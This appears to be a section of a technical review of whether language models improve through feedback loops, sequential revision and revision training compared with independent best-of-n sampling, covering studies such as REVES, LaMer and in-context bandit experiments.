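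Other results suggest that feedback rarely finds answers that independent sampling misses. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all of them when given 64 attempts at each. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) is a benchmark of problems that base models fail to solve, and models trained by reinforcement learning solved only a modest share of them with 1,024 attempts at each. These problems would suit a test of feedback loops, since independent sampling has already failed on them.

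#### The winning answer under the blank prompt

A language model assigns a probability to any text, so one can calculate how likely the best answer from a feedback loop was before the model saw any history. This works for short answers, such as a label or a single number, but is misleading for long ones because every particular wording is improbable. If the model gives each of a solution's 500 tokens a probability of about 83%, the whole text has a probability of roughly 10⁻⁴⁰, even if the model solves the problem every time with different wording.

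Yue and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write 16 solutions to each of two AIME problems before training and 16 after it, then measured each solution's perplexity under the untrained model. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log P over the tokens, where P is the probability the model gives to each token, so more probable text has lower perplexity. The trained model's solutions had perplexities about as low as those of the untrained model's most probable solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the untrained model already contained this reasoning.

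Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a solution, so it can hide a single unlikely step that matters. If one token in a 500-token solution has a probability of one in a million instead of being nearly certain, the perplexity rises by less than 3%, yet that token could begin the one idea that solves the problem. A safer test is to sample many new attempts from the prompt without the history and many from the prompt with it, then compare how often each gives the right answer. The comparison should include histories from failed loops, since a successful loop may only have been lucky.

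#### A random correct answer

Prior knowledge can't help if the experimenter picks the answer at random. Song and colleagues' unseen abstracts come close to this, but a model that knows the field can still guess much of the vocabulary. *LatentGym* (2026), a testbed for agents, includes a cleaner test, the code-breaking game Mastermind. The program picks one of 1,296 equally likely codes, each made of four digits from 1 to 6, and the agent has ten guesses. Ten different guesses without feedback would find the code in 0.8% of games, so a success rate well above that must come from the feedback.

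Success at Mastermind would show that the model had used feedback to reach an answer it couldn't have known beforehand. The model could do this without acquiring a new skill during the game, since its training text probably includes advice on how to play.

#### Shuffled rewards and new inputs

In a shuffled loop, the model sees the same attempts and scores, but the scores are matched to the wrong attempts. If it does as well as it did with correctly matched scores, its gains came from seeing the attempts, perhaps because they helped it avoid repeating itself. If it does worse, the rewards mattered, but the model may still be doing a guided search, because false scores would also mislead a simple word-changing program.

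Improvement on new inputs is harder to explain by search. *LatentGym* defines series of Mastermind games in which all the codes obey a hidden rule, for example that the four digits rise from left to right. Only 15 codes follow that rule. An agent that has worked it out from earlier games has a 1 in 15 chance of guessing the next code on its first try, compared with 1 in 1,296 for an agent that hasn't. The first guess comes before any feedback on the new code, so feedback within the new game can't explain the better odds.

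### Loops that settle on an answer early

Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, studied why loops so rarely find answers that parallel attempts miss. Their loops receive no task reward. The model sees its earlier work and sometimes its own criticism of it, but nothing from a checker or an environment, so the results concern the effect of the history alone. They compared three methods:

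- Reasoning cache: the model writes a one-page summary of its work so far and answers the question again from the summary.
- Self-Refine: the model criticises its last answer and revises it.
- Recursive self-aggregation: the model writes twelve answers, then twelve new ones, each after reading three random answers from the previous round.

Rance and colleagues ran each method with three open models (OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, Google's Gemma 3 12B and IBM's Granite 4.1 8B) on three benchmarks: 400 olympiad questions from IMO-AnswerBench, 39 other competition questions from AMO-Bench-P, and 100 problems about games such as chess. They ran each of the 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark three times. Every loop made 60 attempts at a question, in either 60 rounds of one answer or five rounds of twelve.

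#### What counts as an attractor

The state of a loop is what it has at the end of a round, which is one answer (with a summary, in the case of reasoning cache) or a set of twelve. Rance and colleagues call a set of states A an attractor if it meets these conditions:

1. From any state in A, the chance that the next state lies outside A is below a small number ε₀.
2. A has a basin of attraction, a larger set of states from which the loop ends up in A after some number of rounds with probability above 1 − ε₁.
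3. No smaller part of A meets the first two conditions.

With ε₀ and ε₁ both set to 0.1, a loop inside an attractor stays there for the next round at least 90% of the time.

Two answers almost never have the same wording, so the definition needs a way to tell when they are essentially the same. A small model summarised each answer in four sentences, and an embedding model turned the summary into a list of 256 numbers. An algorithm grouped similar lists, with about twelve answers to a group. Rance and colleagues counted how often the loops moved from one group to another and searched for sets of groups that met the definition. They ignored sets that held fewer than ten states or covered 60% or more of the groups. As a check, they took 100 states inside attractors for each combination and generated a new next state from each. The new state landed in the same attractor 92% to 100% of the time.

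On average, 53.8% of the runs entered an attractor within their first four states, with a range of 23.3% to 88.7% across the 27 combinations. The average was 44% for reasoning cache, 45% for Self-Refine and 73% for recursive self-aggregation. Recursive self-aggregation's average is perhaps higher because it generates twelve answers per round, which gives it more chances to find an attractor.

Entering an attractor is a problem only if it contains no correct answer. One IMO-AnswerBench question asks for the least n such that, in any convex polygon with 1,001 sides, the total length of any n diagonals is at least the total length of the others. One Self-Refine run was in an attractor that contained the correct answer, 499,000, which it gave first and kept returning to. Another run made a different error in each of its first three attempts, then entered an attractor with no correct answer. From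 the fourth attempt on, it repeated a long, false argument that a regular polygon must be the worst case.

To estimate how much attractors reduce accuracy, Rance and colleagues looked at pairs of runs on the same question that both ended in attractors. In 15.4% of the pairs, exactly one of the two attractors contained only wrong answers. So at least 7.7% of attractors were wrong on questions where the same method could reach a right answer. Since 74.7% of runs ended in an attractor, escaping from the wrong ones could raise accuracy by at least 5.8 points. The true gain could be larger because this estimate leaves out questions on which both runs got stuck on wrong answers, but 5.8 points is much less than one might expect from the 53.8%.

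#### Switching models to escape

To avoid attractors, Rance and colleagues pick one of the three models at random for every call, since a wrong answer that traps one model may not trap another. Loops that used only GPT OSS 120B entered an attractor within the first four states in 53.0% of runs on average, compared with 31.8% for the mixed loops. Raising the temperature or rewording the question at every step didn't clearly help, which suggests that the benefit comes from changing models and not just from added randomness.

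The mixed loops covered 3.3 percentage points more problems than 60 parallel attempts. The parallel attempts used the same random mixture of all three models, so the loops' lead isn't simply due to the weaker models contributing answers. However, when the attempts were independent, GPT OSS 120B did better alone than the mixture did. The table averages the reported coverage over the three benchmarks.

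| Method, 60 attempts | GPT OSS 120B alone | Random mixture of three models |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 75.4% | 74.0% |
| Reasoning cache | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| Self-Refine | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 75.2% | 79.5% |

The mixed loops average about 1.9 points above the better baseline, 75.4%. Most of that gain comes from recursive self-aggregation, which is partly a parallel method. The two purely sequential methods beat the baseline by less than one point. Without mixing, the three loops average 75.0%, which is no better than independent sampling.

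Each method made the same number of attempts, but the loops also wrote summaries or criticisms and reread earlier answers. Rance and colleagues plotted coverage against the price of the model calls as well, assuming no discount for cached input, and reported similar gains.

Rance and colleagues conclude that mixed loops reach problems that parallel sampling doesn't. With 60 attempts, though, a problem counts as within reach of independent sampling only if each attempt has at least a 1.7% chance of solving it. Independent sampling would miss an answer that has a 1% chance per attempt 55% of the time, so a larger independent sample could recover some of the loops' extra solutions. Rance and colleagues had drawn 180 independent answers per question but reported only the average coverage of random sets of 60. Reporting the coverage of all 180 would have been a first test of whether a larger sample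 recovers those solutions.

One hand-picked example suggests what mixing models can add. On an olympiad question about a special class of integers, GPT OSS 120B kept answering 17424, from a nearly correct derivation that wrongly included some even numbers. Gemma's usual answer, 132, was worse but came from a different approach. Given both in a mixed loop, GPT OSS 120B identified the inconsistency and changed its answer to 263, which was also wrong. In the next round it reached the right answer, 69169. None of the three models had solved the question alone, either in parallel or in sequence. The loop received no reward showing that 17424 was wrong, so the disagreement between the models partly served that purpose.

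Mixing models also makes a loop abandon correct answers. In recursive self-aggregation, coverage was highest when the loop used GPT OSS 120B for five calls in six, but final accuracy was highest with GPT OSS 120B alone. Starting with the mixture and gradually shifting to GPT OSS 120B alone raised final accuracy by 2.2 points on IMO-AnswerBench and 2.3 on the games.

On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, mixing lowered coverage by 5 to 9 points. Loops entered attractors less often on these puzzles, so mixing only shifted calls from the stronger model to weaker ones. Rance and colleagues suggest that mathematics and games have explicit goals, which a model can wrongly conclude it has met, while these puzzles don't. They didn't test frontier models. When they tested two stronger open models, the single-model baselines already solved 389 and 395 of the 400 IMO-AnswerBench questions, which left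 mixing little room to help.

### Rewards on a stream of different inputs

All these loops work on one problem at a time. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) gave models a new input at every step, which tests whether rewards on some inputs improve the answers to others. One of their tasks, Banking77, uses questions from bank customers, each belonging to one of 77 categories such as "declined transfer". The model reads a question and names a category, and feedback on whether it was right is then added to the prompt. The prompt never lists the categories or gives the correct one after a mistake.

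Monea and colleagues ran this for 10,000 questions. Every 500 steps, they also tested the model on 500 held-out questions, with the history in its prompt at that point. The model got one attempt at each test question and no reward, so the results are a kind of last-attempt score on new inputs.

Best-of-n sampling can't reproduce an improvement on this test. With a checker, independent sampling could try categories for one question until the checker accepted one, but it would carry nothing over to the next question. The test questions have no checker to choose among attempts, so more attempts would at most allow a vote.

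#### The change to the prompt

The obvious prompt, which contains every earlier question, answer and verdict, didn't work. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the held-out questions, as reported in the paper's current version, from September 2025. CLINC150 is a similar task with 150 categories.

| What the prompt contained | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 6.2% | 15.4% |
| All earlier attempts with their verdicts | 17.4% | 10.8% |
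| Only the correct attempts, at a temperature of 2.0 | 57.2% | 80.2% |
| A random tenth of the correct attempts, at a temperature of 1.0 | 72.2% | 83.8% |
| As many correctly labelled examples as fit | 86.2% | 96.0% |

The improvement came from leaving failures out of the prompt and making the process more random. Without the added randomness, models explored too little. At low temperatures, accuracy plateaued early. A temperature of 2.0 made the model try more categories but also caused sudden drops in accuracy.

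Monea and colleagues' more stable solution was to build a new prompt for each question and include each earlier correct attempt with 10% probability. A model's answer depends heavily on which examples it sees, so changing the examples varies its guesses without making each guess erratic. Leaving out most earlier attempts also keeps the prompt short.

The filter resembles Yu and colleagues' reward-filtered loop, but the attempts it keeps answer other questions. When the prompt contains only correct attempts, the model itself may not be learning from rewards. A program has already used the rewards to choose the attempts, and the model can treat them as ordinary worked examples. Monea and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance to learning from examples, but reply that the model has to find the examples itself by guessing, whereas normally an expert supplies them.

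#### Removing and reversing the rewards

Monea and colleagues also changed the verdicts, using Llama 3.1 8B and prompts with a random tenth of the history.

| What the prompt contained | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| Attempts without verdicts | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| Only wrong attempts, marked as wrong | 21.4% | 20.8% |
| All attempts with true verdicts | 45.8% | 58.2% |
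| All attempts, with 10% of verdicts reversed | 39.4% | 58.6% |
| All attempts, with every verdict reversed | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Only correct attempts | 66.0% | 81.4% |

Accuracy rose by about 14 points on both tasks when the prompt contained attempts without verdicts, though the paper describes the gains without rewards as negligible. Seeing the questions and its own guesses seems to help a model even when it isn't told which guesses were right. Accuracy was also above its starting level when the verdicts were reversed.

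Even so, the rewards account for most of the improvement. When the program kept both right and wrong attempts, true verdicts added 15 points on Banking77 and 19 on CLINC150. Only the model could make use of those verdicts, so this is good evidence that it uses the rewards. But it gained more when the program removed the failures, so it was evidently poor at learning from them. Monea and colleagues suggest that a model may need to reason explicitly about its mistakes, which their prompts didn't ask it to do.

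#### Meaningless labels

A category name like "declined transfer" helps the model guess, so part of the gain could come from its prior knowledge of banking. Monea and colleagues therefore replaced every category name with a label such as "label_" followed by a number. This made the right label for each kind of question arbitrary, as in the test with a random correct answer.

Accuracy on Banking77 started at about 2%, close to the 1.3% expected from guessing among 77 labels. With only correct attempts in the prompt and a temperature of 2.0, accuracy reached 45.4% for Llama and 44.2% for Qwen. On CLINC150, it rose from under 1% to 27.6% for Llama and 20.4% for Qwen. Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B reached only 17.4% on Banking77. Accuracy didn't improve when Monea and colleagues withheld the rewards in this setting.

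These results are difficult to explain as selection among fixed policies. There are about 10¹¹³ ways to assign 77 labels to 77 categories, and a model can't have a separate policy for each. It must have worked out the assignment, or part of it, from the rewards. It could already recognise similar questions and follow examples, which the third position can count as existing skills. But it didn't already know answers that depend on an assignment made up for the experiment.

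The evidence comes from models released in 2024 and a simple task with pass/fail rewards. Larger models did better. When the prompt contained a random tenth of the correct attempts and the original category names, the 500-million-parameter version of Qwen2.5 reached 36.4% on Banking77 and the 72-billion-parameter version reached 79.4%. The paper leaves open whether the method works on tasks with many steps, such as programming.

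The method also takes a lot of computation, because using a new random prompt for every question prevents the model from reusing earlier computation. Llama processed about 102 million tokens on Banking77, or about 10,000 per question. Another version extends a fixed set of eight prompts instead, which cut the total to about 539,000 tokens with almost the same accuracy. This version failed with Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller Microsoft model. One of the eight prompts became biased towards a single category, the model began to answer with that category regardless of the question, and the bias spread to the other prompts.

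## Whether training models to revise changes the comparison

Sequential attempts have often only matched independent ones or done worse, but most of the models in those tests had been trained to solve problems in a single attempt. These models may anchor to their own mistakes because they had little training in recovering from them. If so, the weakness comes from the training rather than the method, and a model trained to revise should do better with sequential attempts.

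Developers usually teach models to reason by reinforcement learning on single answers. The model samples a group of answers to a problem, a checker scores them, and an algorithm such as GRPO changes the weights to make answers that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. In training for revision, the prompt contains the problem, a failed attempt and some feedback, and the model earns reward for recovering from the failure. This should raise pₜ, the chance that attempt t succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. The weights are still frozen during the test.

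Training a model to revise also changes how it answers a prompt with no earlier attempts, so the choice of control matters more than it does for models without this training. Comparing the revision loop with independent samples from the same trained model tests whether seeing earlier attempts helps that model. Comparing it with independent samples from the base model, or from a model trained on single answers, tests whether revision training and the loop together beat sampling without either. If researchers compare the trained loop only with other loops, they can show that revision improved, but not that it beats sampling.

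### Why single-attempt accuracy is the wrong target

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *REVES* that two policies can perform equally well on one attempt but very differently over several. In their example, a problem has N possible answers, and one chosen at random is right. One policy always gives the same answer, and the other picks an answer at random each time. Both succeed with probability 1/N on one attempt. Over K attempts, the first policy's probability of success is still 1/N, but the second's is 1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴷ. With ten possible answers and eight attempts, these probabilities are 10% and 57%.

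The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support revision, because neither policy uses the history and the better one is plain independent sampling. The example shows that variety between attempts has a value that single-attempt accuracy doesn't measure. A policy that used the history only to avoid repeating itself would succeed 80% of the time, but the theorem doesn't show whether training can produce one.

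Their other theorem covers methods that revise in more complicated ways, such as a tree search that can return to any earlier attempt. If training makes the model better at recovering from the failed attempts that a simple loop produces, the theorem guarantees the more complicated method a share of the loop's improvement, minus a penalty for how much training changes the failed attempts that each method encounters. The share is smaller if the more complicated method rarely encounters the same failures as the loop.

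The penalty could easily cancel the guarantee, because a failed attempt is a long text and training can greatly change the probability of any particular text. Even solving more problems on the first attempt adds to the penalty, because it makes failed attempts less likely. The theorem also doesn't cover best-of-n, which never revises.

### How REVES turns failures into exercises

REVES relies on the simpler result that the loop's chance of success is the sum, over all attempts, of the chance of reaching each attempt times the chance that it then succeeds. If the first attempt succeeds 20% of the time and a revision succeeds 10% of the time, two attempts succeed with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%. Raising the revision's success rate to 20% raises the total to 36%. Recovering from each failed attempt can therefore be a separate training task with its own reward.

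Ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning rewards the whole sequence instead. If the model answers wrongly twice and then correctly, all three answers get the same credit. Liu, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this evens out over many sequences, but argue that it gives a noisy signal about how to revise. Their method works like this:

1. Let the current model attempt each training problem up to eight times, showing it its last answer and a notice that the answer was incorrect.
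2. Discard sequences that succeeded on the first attempt or never succeeded.
3. Turn the intermediate answers from the other sequences into revision prompts, which ask for a corrected solution, and verification prompts, which ask whether the answer is right.
4. Train on these prompts and the original problems with ordinary single-answer reinforcement learning.
5. Repeat with the updated model, because its old mistakes stop being informative once it no longer makes them.

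They call the wrong answers near misses, but nothing in the procedure measures how close an answer was. If every attempt at a problem had a 30% chance of success regardless of the earlier attempts, 64% of the sequences would pass the filter in step 2. The filter mainly selects problems that the model can sometimes solve.

### REVES against independent sampling

The clearest test used Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The loop allowed up to 32 attempts, gave the model errors from the public example tests, and stopped when a program passed them. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. PAG is multi-turn training in which the model also learns to check its own answers.

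| Training | Single attempt | Loop | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 18.0 | 23.0 | 27.8 |
| Ordinary multi-turn | 19.4 | 25.5 | 28.7 |
| PAG | 19.5 | 25.7 | 30.4 |
| REVES | 18.9 | 29.5 | 29.3 |

REVES training raised the loop's score 6.5 points above single-answer training and 4.0 points above ordinary multi-turn training. The REVES model did about equally well in the loop and with best-of-n, while the other three models did 3.2 to 4.8 points better with best-of-n. REVES training therefore removed the loop's disadvantage without creating a clear advantage. The REVES loop beat best-of-n from the model trained on single answers by 1.7 points but lost to best-of-n from the PAG model by 0.9. The comparison has no best-of-n score for the untrained model, which solved only 4.8% of the problems in one attempt. The highest score, 31.0%, came from a tree search that used the REVES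 model.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues also tried a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that reasons at length. On two sets of LiveCodeBench problems, its loop scored only 2.4 and 0.9 points higher after REVES than after single-answer training. The model's answers averaged about 9,000 tokens, compared with about 2,000 for Qwen, and this length limited how much they could train it. They expect larger gains with more training but haven't shown them.

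The mathematics results look much stronger. With 32 attempts and a checker that knew the answer, the REVES-trained Qwen2.5-7B solved 45.7% of AIME 2024 and 40.5% of AIME 2025, compared with 33.5% and 22.9% after single-answer training. Its accuracy on one attempt was slightly lower. There is no best-of-n column for mathematics, though, and the model was told only that its response was incorrect. It may mainly have learned to give a different answer after being told this, and independent sampling gets some of that variety without any training.

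The mathematics gains also depended on the checker. When the model had four attempts and used its own confidence to decide when to stop, REVES scored 0.9 points higher than single-answer training on AIME 2024 and 2.6 points higher on AIME 2025, but 2.4 points lower on MATH. The same paper reports that a small model matched the best known result for packing 26 circles, but this is weak evidence about frozen models because the researchers trained the model on that problem.

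### A negative result with bare notices

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, did run both kinds of test on every model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. After a wrong answer, a fixed message told the model that its response was incorrect or in the wrong form and that it should reflect and try again. They tried three ways of giving credit:

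- Every response in the sequence gets a reward of 1 if the last one is right.
- Only the last response gets credit.
- Every response gets credit, but the reward falls with the number of attempts t, as 1/log₂(t + 1). It is 1 for a correct first answer, 0.63 for a correct second answer and 0.5 for a correct third.

Each model then made eight sequential attempts and, separately, eight independent ones. In the sequential test, models trained over several turns had no clear advantage over models trained on single answers. In the independent test, the models trained over several turns did worse, most clearly under the first two reward schemes. Those schemes give the same reward for a correct eighth answer as for a correct first one, so they do little to encourage a correct first answer. The third scheme narrowed the gap.

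The independent test is flawed because Liu, Song and colleagues set the temperature to 0. Their eight independent attempts should therefore have been nearly identical and worth little more than one, so the loss they measured is mostly a loss of single-attempt accuracy. The model trained on single answers did about as well on this test as it did with eight sequential attempts, so repeated notices of failure added almost nothing. Independent sampling at an ordinary temperature might have beaten both.

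The results in *REVES* partly agree with theirs. In its experiments, ordinary multi-turn training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's single-attempt accuracy from 17.9% to 14.6% on AIME 2024 and from 10.4% to 7.2% on AIME 2025. The REVES method, which keeps the original problems in its training mix, lowered it by 3.0 and 1.1 points.

### Written feedback during training

Feedback can also help training when the model will answer only once. If all the answers in a GRPO group are wrong, each one's score equals the group's average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses written feedback to learn from such problems. It draws eight answers without feedback. If some are right and some wrong, it trains on the difference as usual, and if all are right, it moves on.

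If all eight answers are wrong, GPT-4o describes the main error and suggests a fix. The method inserts this text at a fixed place in the model's reasoning and draws eight new answers, for up to two rounds. If some of the new answers are right and some are wrong, the method trains on them with GRPO. If all of them are right, a separate objective raises their probability relative to the wrong answers from the previous round, so training again rewards the recovery.

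In the main test, the trained models had one attempt per problem and no feedback. Averaged over eight mathematics, science and general reasoning benchmarks, Qwen3-4B solved 50.3% before training, 61.2% after GRPO and 68.4% after MulFeRL. Qwen2.5-7B solved 30.2%, 39.6% and 46.3%. These large gains are in the blank-prompt policy, which best-of-n samples from, so MulFeRL could make independent sampling stronger too. The main experiments don't compare a revision loop with independent sampling from either the trained or the base model.

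Li and colleagues tested revision on TheoremQA, a set of questions that require applying theorems. GPT-4o gave feedback without revealing the answers. The MulFeRL model scored highest at every turn, but it also started highest, so its higher scores don't show that it used the feedback better. All the methods' scores levelled off in later turns.

### Training agents across episodes

An agent in a game can use one episode to gather information and the next to act on it. Meta-reinforcement learning trains agents to do this by rewarding their total score over several episodes of the same task. It directly rewards doing better in later episodes, whereas algorithm distillation trained a network to imitate another agent's learning.

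*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains Qwen3-4B with a meta-RL method called LaMer. The agent gets up to three episodes from the same starting state and writes a reflection after each failure. A success earns 10 points, and the credit is multiplied by 0.6 for each episode further back. If the agent fails twice and then succeeds, its first episode gets about 0.6² × 10 = 3.6 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would give it nothing. To make the comparison fair, both methods trained on 24 episodes per task in each update, which LaMer ran as eight series of three and ordinary reinforcement learning ran independently.

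The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one and three attempts by LaMer and by GiGPO, the strongest of the single-episode training methods. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and Webshop is a simulated online shop.

| Environment | GiGPO, one attempt | GiGPO, three attempts | LaMer, one attempt | LaMer, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
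| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

LaMer does worse than GiGPO on the first attempt in Minesweeper and Webshop but overtakes it on later attempts, as one would expect from an agent that has learned to explore first. It would therefore be the worse choice in these environments for a user who allows only one attempt. If GiGPO's three attempts were independent, as pass@3 usually implies, the table compares LaMer's loop with independent sampling from a different trained model.

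The comparison doesn't include independent sampling from LaMer, which could be a strong baseline. Jiang and colleagues found that LaMer's attempts vary more than those of agents trained on single episodes. If all Minesweeper boards were equally hard, three independent attempts at LaMer's first-attempt success rate would solve 82.5% of them. Real boards differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, but not obviously below LaMer's 74.4%.

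LaMer's performance also depended on which parts of its earlier episodes were in the prompt. With only the raw record of those episodes, it solved 34.8% of the Sokoban puzzles within three attempts. With only its written reflections, it solved 56.4%, and with both, 55.9%. Reflections alone were also best in Minesweeper and Webshop, so even after training for revision, the agent did better when the prompt left out its failed attempts.

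#### Games outside the training set

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, tested whether the skill carries over to new games. They used their method, ORBIT, to train Qwen3-8B on five games, including Wordle, Minesweeper and Blackjack, with the number of successes over three episodes as the reward. They then tested the model on mazes and Mastermind, which were not used in training. Mastermind is only partly new, though, because Wordle players also infer a hidden sequence from feedback on guesses.

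In the third episode, ORBIT solved 55% of the mazes and 59% of the Mastermind games, compared with 22% and 27% for the base model and 45% and 21% for a model trained on single episodes. ORBIT's success rate also rose from one episode to the next in both games. Because the score counts only the latest attempt, the rise shows that the history of earlier episodes helps.

ORBIT's third-episode success rate doesn't show that the loop beats best-of-n. The task stays the same across episodes, so some third-episode successes may come from an agent repeating moves that won earlier. Lin and colleagues don't report a best-of-three baseline in their main comparison. If the base model succeeded at its third-episode rate in independent attempts, three attempts would solve up to 53% of the mazes and 61% of the Mastermind games. ORBIT's third-episode rate is only a lower bound on the share of tasks it solved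 in at least one episode, so its lead over best-of-three could be large or nonexistent.

### Bare notices and informative feedback

Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the feedback. If a model is told only that its attempt failed, revision can help only if the model uses that attempt. An error message or a revealed Minesweeper cell gives the model information that a fresh attempt lacks.

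The results mostly fit this explanation. In *REVES*, ordinary multi-turn training improved the 32-attempt loop by 1.4 to 7.8 points in all nine combinations of model and programming test, where the loop received test errors. In mathematics, where it received only notices of failure, the change ranged from −3.2 to +3.7 points. LaMer gained 13.5 points between one attempt and three in Sokoban, where the agent can see the whole board, but 30.3 in Minesweeper and 21.3 in Webshop, where an earlier episode can reveal something hidden.

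Li and colleagues varied the feedback while keeping the training method the same. Qwen3-4B averaged 61.3% when a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote the feedback, almost the same as GRPO without feedback. It averaged 65.6% with feedback from the untrained Qwen3-4B and 68.4% with feedback from GPT-4o. Feedback has to be good enough to be worth the extra computation, although this experiment measured single attempts, not revision.

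The feedback can't explain the whole difference between *REVES* and the negative result, because *REVES* trained its models with bare notices, even for programming, and improved their mathematics loops by far more than ordinary multi-turn training did. The other differences include harder problems, separate credit for each recovery and a higher temperature at test time.
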